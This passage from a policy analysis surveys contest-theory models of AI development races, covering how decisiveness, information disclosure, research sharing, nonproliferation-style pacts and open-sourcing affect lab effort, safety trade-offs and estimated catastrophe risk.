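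If the race starts out less decisive, a smaller cut in decisiveness is enough to reduce effort. With ω = 0.1 and a starting r of 1, effort falls once r is below about 0.41. With ω = 0.5 and the same starting r, any cut reduces effort.

If a government phased in a large cut over several years and the companies adjusted at each step, they would race harder before they slowed down. Officials who judged the policy by its early results might abandon it just before it started to work. A cut that stopped halfway for political reasons could leave the race permanently faster than before.

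Shrinking the prize avoids this problem in the Tullock model. If a tax takes the same percentage of the prize from whoever wins, both sides cut their effort by that percentage and their chances of winning stay the same, so selection quality doesn't fall. There is also no threshold to cross. For a government that wanted only to reduce effort, a tax would therefore be more predictable than a partial cut in decisiveness.

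The thresholds depend on Tullock's formula and on the discouragement effect it produces. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) argues that this effect has no robust theoretical foundation in contests where everyone chooses effort once. In some widely used models, inequality can raise total effort instead of lowering it. A government should therefore not treat 1.18 or 0.21 as a target for a real industry.

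A different kind of model gives some support to the broader warning that more randomness can increase effort. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) studies how an organizer can get the most effort from a very large number of contestants. The more precisely the organizer can assess them, the stronger the case for adding a lottery, because it motivates even those who will not win.

### When nobody knows how decisive the race is

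A government that doesn't know the contest's decisiveness, r, can't be sure how a policy will affect total effort. Suppose ω = 0.1 and a new law halves r. If r was 4, total effort doesn't change. If r was 2, it rises by 65 percent, and if r was 0.4, it falls by 42 percent.

The contestants may not know r either. *Rent-seeking with uncertain discriminatory power* (2019) studies two-player Tullock contests in which both players know r, neither does, or only one does. Each case has exactly one equilibrium, so uncertainty about r does not by itself make the outcome indeterminate.

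When neither side knows r, each responds to its average incentive over the possible values. The weaker side still spends the fraction ω of what its rival spends, because that ratio doesn't depend on r. Total effort is therefore the average of the totals they would spend if they knew r. If ω = 0.1 and r is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, total effort is 0.077, halfway between 0.063 (r = 0.25) and 0.091 (r = 1).

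Contestants choose their effort based on what they believe r is, but their chances of winning also depend on its actual value. If a government reduced r from 1 to 0.25 and the companies didn't notice, they would keep spending 0.091. The stronger side's chance of winning would still drop from 91 to 64 percent, so selection would get worse without any saving in effort. A cut in decisiveness slows companies down only if they can see it and expect it to last.

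An organizer who knows more about r than the contestants do can also decide what to tell them. Feng (2020), in *Information disclosure on the contest mechanism*, found that an organizer who wants the most effort should reveal either everything or nothing. This result does not show what a government that wants less effort should disclose.

### Contestants who choose their own luck

In the Tullock model, contestants have no control over luck, but in practice they can add to it. A side that expects to lose an orderly competition risks little by gambling, and its gamble makes the result a worse guide to who is stronger.

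Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, left effort out of their model and let contestants choose only between a safe approach and a risky one, such as working hastily instead of thoroughly. In one version, each contestant is equally likely to be strong or weak and doesn't know the others' types. If everyone plays safe, a strong contestant always beats a weak one. The risky approach gives a strong contestant a 25 percent chance of the best possible result and a weak one a 20 percent chance. Otherwise, it brings the worst possible result.

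With two contestants, both play safe. A weak contestant who plays safe has a 25 percent chance of winning, because it has a 50 percent chance of facing another weak contestant and then a 50 percent chance of winning the tie. Gambling would give it only a 20 percent chance. The winner is strong whenever at least one contestant is strong, which happens 75 percent of the time.

Adding a third contestant leads weak contestants to gamble. A weak contestant who plays safe wins only if both rivals are weak and it then wins the three-way tie, which happens just 8 percent of the time. A strong contestant wins only about 67 percent of the time, even though 87.5 percent of groups now include one. As the number of contestants grows without limit, everyone gambles and a strong contestant wins 56 percent of the time. If public computing power brought many new developers into the AI race, this model would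 predict more haste and could predict worse selection.

*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018) lets contestants take any gamble that leaves their average performance unchanged. For example, two rivals might know each other's ability, with one half as able as the other. If both performed at their average level, the weaker one would always lose. By accepting a very poor performance half the time, it can perform much better the other half and win 25 percent of the time, the same chance as the weaker side has in an all-pay auction with ω = 0.5.

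Fiercer competition makes such gambles more attractive, so reducing competition does not necessarily harm selection. Fang and Noe consider a university with many more applicants than places. If there are enough applicants, the university can approve more than it can admit and choose among them by lottery without lowering the average quality of its students. In Sahm's model, by contrast, cutting r below 2 always reduces the stronger side's chance of winning.

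The Tullock tables may therefore overstate the selection losses in contests where gambling is easy. But Fang and Noe's lottery result requires many contestants for each place, and a race between a handful of leading AI developers may not meet that condition.

### Whether the strongest contestant should win

A win by the stronger side does not necessarily benefit the public, though the discussion so far has counted it as a success. Giebe and Gürtler (2024) note in *Player strength and effort in contests* that contest models usually call a side strong because it values the prize more or has lower costs, and that other definitions can change which side works harder.

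Fang and Noe distinguish the ability to do well in a contest from the ability the organizer is looking for. They assume that the two go together, but some of their examples show how competition can reward one without the other. Local officials competing for promotion may manipulate their reports of economic output, and researchers competing for grants may falsify their data. Comparing the reports or the data more precisely would not help an organizer find the better official or researcher.

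Developers in an AI race give up some safety to move faster. A developer that worries little about accidents minds this less, which makes it "strong" in the model's sense, so more decisiveness helps the less careful side. If the more careful developer is the weaker one, with ω = 0.5, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent in a lottery to 33 percent at r = 1 and 25 percent in an all-pay auction. Cutting r from 2 to 1.38 still raises effort by 11 percent, but it also raises the careful developer's chance from 25 to 28 percent. A government might reasonably accept the extra effort to improve the careful developer's chance.

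The fastest developer could also be the most careful, for example if its lead brings in money for more safety work, but a government will probably not know whether it is. If the government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the stronger side is also the better winner for society, replacing a lottery with an all-pay auction at ω = 0.5 raises the chance that the better side wins only from 50 to 55 percent. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance, the switch leaves the better side's chance at 50 percent, and the case for keeping the race decisive has to rest on something other than selection.

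### Effort that benefits others

That case could rest on the value of the effort itself. Fan and colleagues observe that losing firms' work is not always wasted, because what they learn in a contest can help with later discoveries. Lagerlöf's *A Theory of Rent Seeking with Informational Foundations* shows that even lobbying can be worth what interest groups spend on it, because the groups give the decision maker information when they compete to influence a decision.

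At ω = 0.5, if the designer again counts the prize's value to the winner and subtracts the wasted effort, the all-pay auction is better than the lottery only if more than two thirds of the effort has social value. AI research might meet that threshold if effort is measured as money spent on useful products, but it clearly doesn't if effort means safety given up, since more of that leaves the public worse off.

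Bruckner and Sahm object that useful effort does not require a contest. A primary election may generate publicity and raise turnout, but the party would do at least as well by spending the same money directly on the general election. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted medical discoveries from AI could pay for that research without encouraging a race. Direct funding works for benefits that officials can identify in advance, but the information in Lagerlöf's model is harder to buy separately because the decision maker gets it from rivals who are trying to win.

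## Models of AI races: how decisiveness changes risk

The theorems about Tullock contests predict how much effort rivals exert, while several models of AI races calculate the probability that haste causes a disaster. In most cases these models cover, a less decisive race is safer. As in the Tullock contest, the exceptions occur when one side is far ahead.

### Two states choosing how much safety to give up

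Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state starts with a capability, x, which reflects its wealth and military spending and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, and the logistic formula with decisiveness m turns the two performances into each state's chance of winning. A state that performs better by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 88 percent of the time at m = 20.

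With probability s the winner's technology works, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, worth 0 to both states. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − η, where η is "enmity", the harm a state suffers when its rival wins. If P is the first state's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

s₁ × P + (1 − η) × s₂ × (1 − P)

Giving up some safety raises P but makes a win less likely to end well.

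The trade-off is easiest to see when both states are equally capable and know it. Each wins half the time, so an extra unit of safety is worth 1/2 to a state. It also lowers the state's chance of winning by m/4, and winning is better than losing by ηs. The two effects balance when

s = 2 / (ηm)

With decisiveness η = 0.9, both states choose full safety until m, the harm from losing, reaches about 2.2. At m = 5 they choose a safety level of 0.44, which leaves a 56 percent chance of disaster, and at m = 10 the chance rises to 78 percent. Because only the product of η and m matters here, halving the harm from losing would reduce the danger as much as halving decisiveness.

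In the base model, only the winner's safety counts, but labs that finish second in an AI race also train and run dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety count too. Each state then benefits less from its own safety. When the winner's and loser's safety count equally, η = 0.9, and neither state knows how capable it is, both choose 45 percent less safety than in the base model.

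### What the states know about each other

The effect of decisiveness also depends on what the states know. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three settings, simulating each with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9.

If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same level of safety. Cutting corners changes the result only when their capabilities are nearly equal, and neither can tell whether they are. With the simulated values, the formula gives zero risk until m reaches about 4.8, 11 percent at m = 10, and close to 20 percent when m is very large. A policy could therefore remove the danger by keeping m below that threshold, without making the race a pure lottery, much as effort stops at low decisiveness in Hirshleifer's example.

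When each state knows only its own capability, strong states are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak states take risks. In a fully decisive race, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (1 + η), which is 0.76 for the strongest possible state and close to zero for the weakest. The overall risk of disaster is about 49 percent.

The paper proves that risk rises with m in both of these settings, except where it stays at zero. When capabilities are public, the paper proves only that risk is higher as m grows without limit than as m approaches zero. In between, risk could fall as m rises. According to a note in the August 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues, risk in the simulations first climbs steeply and then falls slightly once m is above 20.

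When capabilities are public knowledge, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close give up most of their safety to get ahead. In the simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

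The crossover at 6 comes from one pair of parameter values and may not hold elsewhere, so a government considering whether AI labs should disclose how advanced their systems are can't treat it as a general dividing line. The paper's condition for public knowledge to be more dangerous in a fully decisive race requires μ to be above 2.8 when η = 0.9. That is about twice the simulated value. At the simulated values, the paper's strategies imply nearly the same risk, about 49 percent, whether capabilities are private or public.

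Their historical cases of public and private knowledge come from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 to its own 40. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed publicly that the two countries were close, and it sped up the delayed American space program. These cases illustrate how information affects a race, but they provide no comparison between high and low decisiveness.

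### Close rivals and distant ones

Risk can fall as m rises because a careful leader may be far enough ahead to win safely. One can see this in the payoff formula by comparing two equally capable states with two whose capabilities differ by 1. In each pair, both states know each other's capabilities, and η is again 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Disaster risk, equal states | Disaster risk, capability gap of 1 |
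|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

With a gap of 1 and no limit on decisiveness, the leader chooses full safety and still wins for certain. The laggard is reckless, but this does no harm because it never gets to use the technology. At m = 5, the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.34 and wins 16 percent of the time. If m falls further, the laggard wins slightly more often but has less to gain from cutting corners, and the risk declines again.

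Risk in this model also follows an inverted U as decisiveness increases, but for a different reason than in the Tullock contest, where cutting decisiveness can make the leader work harder. In this model, the leader barely changes its behavior, and the danger comes from careless laggards winning more often.

Gaps this large are uncommon in the simulated race. If both capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.44, they differ by 1 or more only about 9 percent of the time, so the average risk depends mostly on closer pairs, for which a less decisive race is usually safer. A government that knew one country or company was far ahead should not rely on that average.

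### The atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues take much of the history in their atomic-bomb example from Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). While estimates of the critical mass still varied enormously, American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on nuclear fission in open journals. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. It increased spending on the Manhattan Project to 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944. In 1945 it went ahead with the Trinity test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere.

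The order of events roughly fits the model, but it is weak evidence. Nobody measured decisiveness, so the paper infers it from how confident scientists and officials were. It also dates the start of American secrecy to around 1940, when by its own account the uncertainty was still large. The United States entered the war in December 1941, which raised enmity and military budgets just as the technical uncertainty was shrinking. The test also doesn't clearly show that the project sacrificed safety, because Teller's team had already calculated that ignition was improbable.

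The United States may not have had a serious competitor. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942. In the model, a mistaken belief can still cause a race, since states act on what they believe. But fear of losing the race to Germany cannot explain all the risks the Manhattan Project took. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their manuscript that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

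### Three labs and the value of a month

In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research during a takeoff period. The period starts with an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer running the dangerous systems it already has.

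At full speed, with half of computing power going to capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's future profits.

The model's main result is a "racing hurdle", the amount of danger a month of delay must remove before a racing lab will accept it. Let V be the reduction in accumulated danger if the whole industry arrives a month later. With N equal labs, each lab's systems account for 1/N of the danger, so a lab that delays alone removes only V/N.

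The lab weighs this against two benefits of arriving a month earlier. First, its profits come sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate (not the r of the Tullock contest). Second, it becomes more likely to win the commercial prize. In a logistic contest, a month's gain raises its chance by κ × p(1 − p), where p is its current chance. With N equal labs, p is 1/N, so the increase is κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of the lab's total expected earnings, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

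The lab stops speeding up when the danger it adds cancels out the two benefits:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is then 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent a month. Labs that chose a common speed to maximize their joint profits would accept a delay if V were at least r, which is 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from each month of delay to accept it.

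### Changing decisiveness in the model

Gan then changes κ and leaves everything else as it was, which is close to the policy experiment a government would want to run.

| κ per month | Racing hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.0375 (half) | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
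| 0.075 (baseline) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.15 (double) | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Halving decisiveness cuts research by more than four fifths but lengthens the takeoff by only 11 months, because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage. That delay still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 26 percentage points. Doubling decisiveness raises the probability by only 6 points, because labs must keep 5 percent of their computing power for safety and can't put more than the rest into research. At that limit, they stop serving customers. Real companies would probably hold back sooner, since they need the revenue, which Gan leaves out of the labs' payoff.

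In the paper, a common speed limit that delays arrival by at most 12 months would reduce the risk to 47 percent, about the same as halving κ. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, with κ unchanged, would reduce the risk only to 54 percent. The labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent, which would cancel some of the benefit.

The number of labs matters nearly as much as κ. Two racing labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on research and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four or five labs would spend 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab added its own danger instead, labs might not race harder as their number grew, but total risk would still rise, up to the five labs that Gan considers.

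A policy that lowered decisiveness could therefore lose some of its effect by attracting competitors. If κ halved and a fourth lab joined, the racing hurdle would be 5.8 percent a month instead of 4.5. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting an industry among more labs pushes it toward speed, even when its total resources stay the same.

### Where the value of κ comes from

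The result for halving κ is only as reliable as the starting value of 0.075, which Gan chose so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The fitted κ would be 0.061 if the assumed share were 25 percent and 0.082 if it were 75 percent.

The fitted value depends far more on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a cautious lower case. A month of delay then removes much less danger, so a much less decisive contest is enough to explain why the labs don't slow down. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which implies a κ of about 0.01 with the same prize. A lab that arrived a year early would improve its odds against a rival by only 12 percent, compared with almost 150 percent in the baseline. Since nothing about customers or competition differs between the two cases, readers can't learn from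 the model how decisive the AI market is.

The contest also explains less of the danger in the lower case, where the full-speed risk is 75 percent. Racing labs go faster than labs acting together because they compete for the prize and because each takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between the racing risk and the 6 percent risk under a common speed. But if each lab first had to take into account all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward would close only 39 percent of the original gap.

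| Catastrophe probability at full speed | Gap closed by removing the contest first | Gap closed by removing it second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

No value of κ fits if the takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. In the low-risk case, the labs would exceed the assumed speed even with no contest, so lowering decisiveness could not slow them to it. A government that thinks AI is only slightly dangerous therefore has less reason to want a slower race and is less able to get one this way.

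### A choice between racing and pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either pauses, which makes its development completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Racing gives a state an advantage of 0.15 in the logistic formula over one that pauses.

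The model divides the gap between the states by technological uncertainty, σ, and has no parameter called decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues multiply the gap by their decisiveness parameter, m, so 1/σ plays the same role as m. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to m = 10, and a σ of 0.2 corresponds to m = 5.

Whether a state pauses depends on C, the harm from losing control of the technology, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. For a winner-take-all race, the paper's formulas give the lowest C at which pausing is the better choice.

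| Situation | Lowest C at m = 10 | Lowest C at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal states, rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| State 0.2 behind, rival pauses | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| State 0.2 behind, rival races | 16.4 | 3.6 |

Suppose the states are equal and the harm from losing control is 1. When decisiveness m is 10, each state races regardless of what it expects the other to do. At m = 5, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. If the harm were 3, the outcome would depend on trust at m = 10, and at m = 5 each state would pause even if its rival raced. Lower decisiveness can change whether an agreement is possible, an effect that a model of gradual slowing would miss.

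There is a small exception when the gap is large. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and its rival races, the leader pauses whatever the value of C when m = 10. When m = 5, it pauses only if C is at least 0.15, because its lead protects it less.

The word "moratorium" is somewhat misleading, because one of the two states still wins when both pause. The model is closer to a choice between careful and careless development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always wins. Incentives could be different in a race that might have no winner.

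### An early model with fixed decisiveness

Much earlier, Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, allowed for the possibility that nobody succeeds. In their model, a team that invests x against a rival's y succeeds with probability

a × x / (b + x + y)

where a is the team's highest possible chance of success and b reflects the difficulty of the research. They call this an all-pay contest because losers also pay for their investment, but it is not an all-pay auction. The formula resembles a Tullock contest with r = 1, and since it has no parameter for decisiveness, the model can't show what would happen if decisiveness fell.

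In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a stronger team can deter weaker rivals from entering the race at all. They assume that teams maximize their chance of success as long as they expect to break even. The team with the best combination of technology and costs then invests so much that nobody else can enter without expecting a loss. If that team maximizes profit instead, it invests less, and a weaker competitor may join.

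Naudé and Dimitri also consider a second prize for useful results that fall short of general intelligence. In their model, this prize leaves losing teams better off but still increases investment, because it adds to what teams can earn without reducing the winner's reward. Public contracts or awards for runners-up could therefore speed up an AI race even while making it less winner-take-all. A tax on the winning system reduces investment, and they propose setting it higher for more dangerous systems.

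### If one lab is ahead

In the models by Gan, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, and by Roussel and colleagues, lower decisiveness usually reduces danger. These results are not three independent pieces of evidence, because all three models use the logistic formula and assume that a disaster hurts every competitor. They also treat decisiveness as a number that can change on its own, without showing how a law would change it.

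Gan's result also depends on the labs being equal. Each lab wins a third of the time whatever κ is, so p(1 − p), the measure of closeness, never changes and the discouragement effect can't appear.

The payoff formula gives a rough idea of how much inequality it would take. For a lab with a chance p of winning, and with Gan's baseline prize, arriving a month earlier raises the expected payoff through the contest by

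κ × 3p(1 − p) / (1 + 3p)

At κ = 0.075, this gain is 2.5 percent a month for each of three equally advanced labs, and 2.1 percent for a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other. Halving κ would reduce the leader's gain to 1.2 percent a month, so the policy would still weaken its incentive to hurry. A small cut in κ would strengthen that incentive only if the lead were longer than about 21 months, which is longer than the whole takeoff lasts at full speed.

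If the market is much more decisive than Gan assumes, a shorter lead is enough. At κ = 0.3, halving κ would more than double the gain for a lab that is a year ahead, from 1.2 to 2.6 percent a month. These figures assume a fixed lead, but in a real race the lead would change as the labs responded to each other. They suggest that, with the baseline κ, Gan's conclusion would still hold if the labs differed moderately, but they don't show what the labs would do in equilibrium.

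Gan does make the labs unequal in one experiment, where a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent. The other two then slow down from 50 to 35 percent, because each now faces one serious rival instead of two. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a leading country and a follower. A wider lead gives the leader more time to respond if the follower breaks an agreement, but it does not change the odds of winning the race, so that model can't be used to test discouragement either.

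Weaker competitors may not give up as the Tullock model predicts. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, a laggard that is not very capable, or whose relations with the leader are only moderately hostile, avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, which fits the idea of discouragement. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose unsafe development when it offered a chance to recover. If laggards gamble like this, making the race less decisive would give them less reason to gamble but also let their gambles succeed more often.

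In the models of Gan, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues, competitors choose their strategy once, whereas real companies can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change speed at any moment, so each can hold back as long as the other does. But a firm's most advanced systems stay private for a while. The longer they do, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it is to break a mutual slowdown. Requiring firms to reveal new capabilities sooner could make restraint easier to sustain, even if the race remained just as decisive.

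## Models of AI races: how sharing research changes the incentive to race

The models so far lower decisiveness simply by changing a parameter. Compulsory research sharing is one of the few policies whose effect on that parameter can be calculated from theory, because a finding that reaches a rival adds less to a developer's lead.

The fraction of one developer's research progress that also advances its rival is the spillover rate, β. Suppose two labs do research x and y, and each lab's performance is its own research plus β times its rival's. The first lab's lead is then

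(x + βy) − (y + βx) = (1 − β)(x − y)

In a logistic contest, each lab's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two labs' research, so sharing a fraction β of their findings multiplies the contest's decisiveness, m, by exactly 1 − β. At β = 0.5 the contest is half as decisive. At β = 1 each lab gets everything the other finds, so research has no effect on who wins.

### Less spending, but almost as much progress

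Suppose the two labs are equal, the prize is worth 100 and m = 0.04, but each unit of research costs more than the last, so that x units cost x²/20. Without sharing, one more unit adds 1 to a lab's expected winnings and x/10 to its costs, so each lab does 10 units. With sharing, one more unit adds only 1 − β to expected winnings, so each lab does 10(1 − β) units. Each lab also gains β times its rival's research, so its capability is 10(1 − β)(1 + β), or 10(1 − β²).

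| Spillover rate (β) | Research per lab | Cost per lab | Capability per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.5 each lab does half as much research as before and spends a quarter as much, yet its capability falls by only a quarter.

In a Tullock contest, sharing also raises both labs' performance, which makes any given lead proportionally smaller. With r = 1, a prize of 100 and a constant cost of 1 per unit, each of two equal labs does 25(1 − β)/(1 + β) units of research. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 cuts each lab's research from 25 units to 8.3 and its capability from 25 to 12.5.

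Sharing can therefore reduce spending more than it slows progress. That would be enough for a government worried about labs cutting corners to outdo each other. It would help less if the danger is capability advancing faster than safety research, because capability falls by much less than spending.

The slowdown could even disappear, because openness reduces duplicated work, as Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. In the logistic example with β = 0.5, capability would return to 10 if each unit of research achieved about 15 percent more, even with each lab spending only a third of what it spent without sharing. But a rule that forces developers to be open also reduces the monopoly profits that reward research. Bostrom concludes that such a rule could speed up or slow down progress, depending on the form of openness.

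### Publishing every finding at once

Gan analyzes the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately and all labs work from one shared frontier. Gan proves that the labs then choose the pace that maximizes their joint profits.

When labs share research, no lab can get ahead, because each lab's findings bring every lab's arrival date forward equally. This removes the contest, which lowers the racing hurdle from 8.3 to 0.75 percent a month when there are three labs.

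Second, a lab that arrives a month earlier brings its rivals forward too, so it faces all the danger from arriving earlier instead of a third of it. This lowers the hurdle by another two thirds, to 0.25 percent, the same as for labs acting together.

With Gan's baseline numbers, the second step alone cuts the share of computing power used for research from 0.33 to 0.06 percent, lengthens the takeoff from 55 to 69 months, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12 to 6 percent.

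Gan's theorem covers only complete sharing, but the same reasoning gives a hurdle for partial sharing. If each lab's progress depends on its own research plus β times each rival's, the condition for equal labs becomes

V = (Nr + (1 − β)κ(N − 1)π) / (1 + β(N − 1))

The factor 1 − β in the numerator is the fall in decisiveness. The denominator reflects the extra danger a lab creates when its findings also speed up its rivals.

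| Spillover rate (β), three labs | Racing hurdle per month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% |
| 0.25 | 4.25% |
| 0.5 | 2.25% |
| 0.75 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.25% |

Sharing a quarter of all research would lower the hurdle slightly more than halving κ, which lowers it to 4.5 percent. If the labs settle where this condition holds, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to just under 49 percent. At β = 0.5, it would be below 33 percent, the figure Gan reports for a hurdle of 2.75 percent. Partial sharing has such a large effect here because the labs are equal and all fear the same catastrophe.

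Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal. Publication takes time, which gives the publishing lab a head start. At κ = 0.075, a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. The temptation to race in secret would be greatest when the policy was working, because a small effort could overtake rivals that had almost stopped. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

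Bostrom notes that if every developer has the same algorithms, differences in performance will come mainly from computing power and data. Labs that share research could then still compete by buying more chips. They can't do so in Gan's model, where each lab's computing power grows at the same fixed rate.

### A leader that pays its rival in knowledge

A state can also share research in exchange for its rival staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that accumulate knowledge about AI, with one starting ahead. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings some immediate benefit, and the leader keeps all of the benefit from discoveries its rival lacks. At some unknown point, a discovery produces a transformative technology, which brings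 a lasting gain to the state that gets it first and a lasting loss to the other.

The states can make a pact in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays constant, and the leader is certain to reach the transformative technology first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without funding the research, and it avoids the leader's mistakes because the leader has already tested what it shares. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently.

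Whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the lead is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. This happens when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, sometimes without being offered anything.

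High stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter of its value in the same example, the laggard will accept the pact at any gap, but the leader refuses to share at any gap because it has less to fear from a race. A policy that made losing less harmful would therefore prevent the agreement that averts a race here, even though it would reduce effort in a Tullock contest.

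In some cases, the leader can keep the laggard from racing by sharing knowledge but not by offering money. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind with each discovery the leader makes, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing earlier, while it still has a chance, so the deal fails from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only money works.

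The pact can hold despite some secrecy. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still prefer to comply when the transformative technology is far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one older discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. But after a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

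This arrangement makes AI development safer by ending one of the two research programs. The leader continues its research at the same pace, because states in the model can only do research or not. Compulsory sharing could prevent such a pact, because if a law gave the laggard the leader's discoveries unconditionally, the leader could no longer offer them in return for restraint.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built them within a decade, and they secured provisions on access to civilian nuclear technology. The negotiations fit the model's account of a laggard that is close enough to demand something in return. The case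 is weaker evidence that sharing knowledge caused their restraint, because alliances also protected many of these countries. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that recipients of civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely.

### When a developer gains by opening its own model

Some developers share their research even when no law or agreement requires it. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when sharing helps a developer win. In their model, a developer that opens its AI model gains from outsiders' improvements and from a better reputation, which helps it recruit. Its rivals also gain, because they can study the model and build on it. Each developer cares only about its position relative to its best rival, so it opens its model if doing so helps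 it more than it helps whichever rival is strongest afterwards.

Suppose three developers have capabilities of 100, 90 and 60. If the third opens its model, it might gain 5 from the community while helping the leader by only 1, which would narrow the gap between them by 4. If the leader opens its model, it might also gain 5 but help the second developer by 8, which would shrink its lead by 3. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers far behind have the most reason to open their models when everyone else's are closed.

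A leader may still be willing to help a distant rival, because only its lead over the closest one matters. It may also share part of its work, for example by releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) but not its training methods. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 100, 90 and 80, and full openness would add 5 to the leader, 3 to the second developer and 23 to the third. The leader does best by going halfway to full openness. Up to that point its lead over the second developer grows, but beyond it the third developer becomes the closest rival and gains much faster than the leader.

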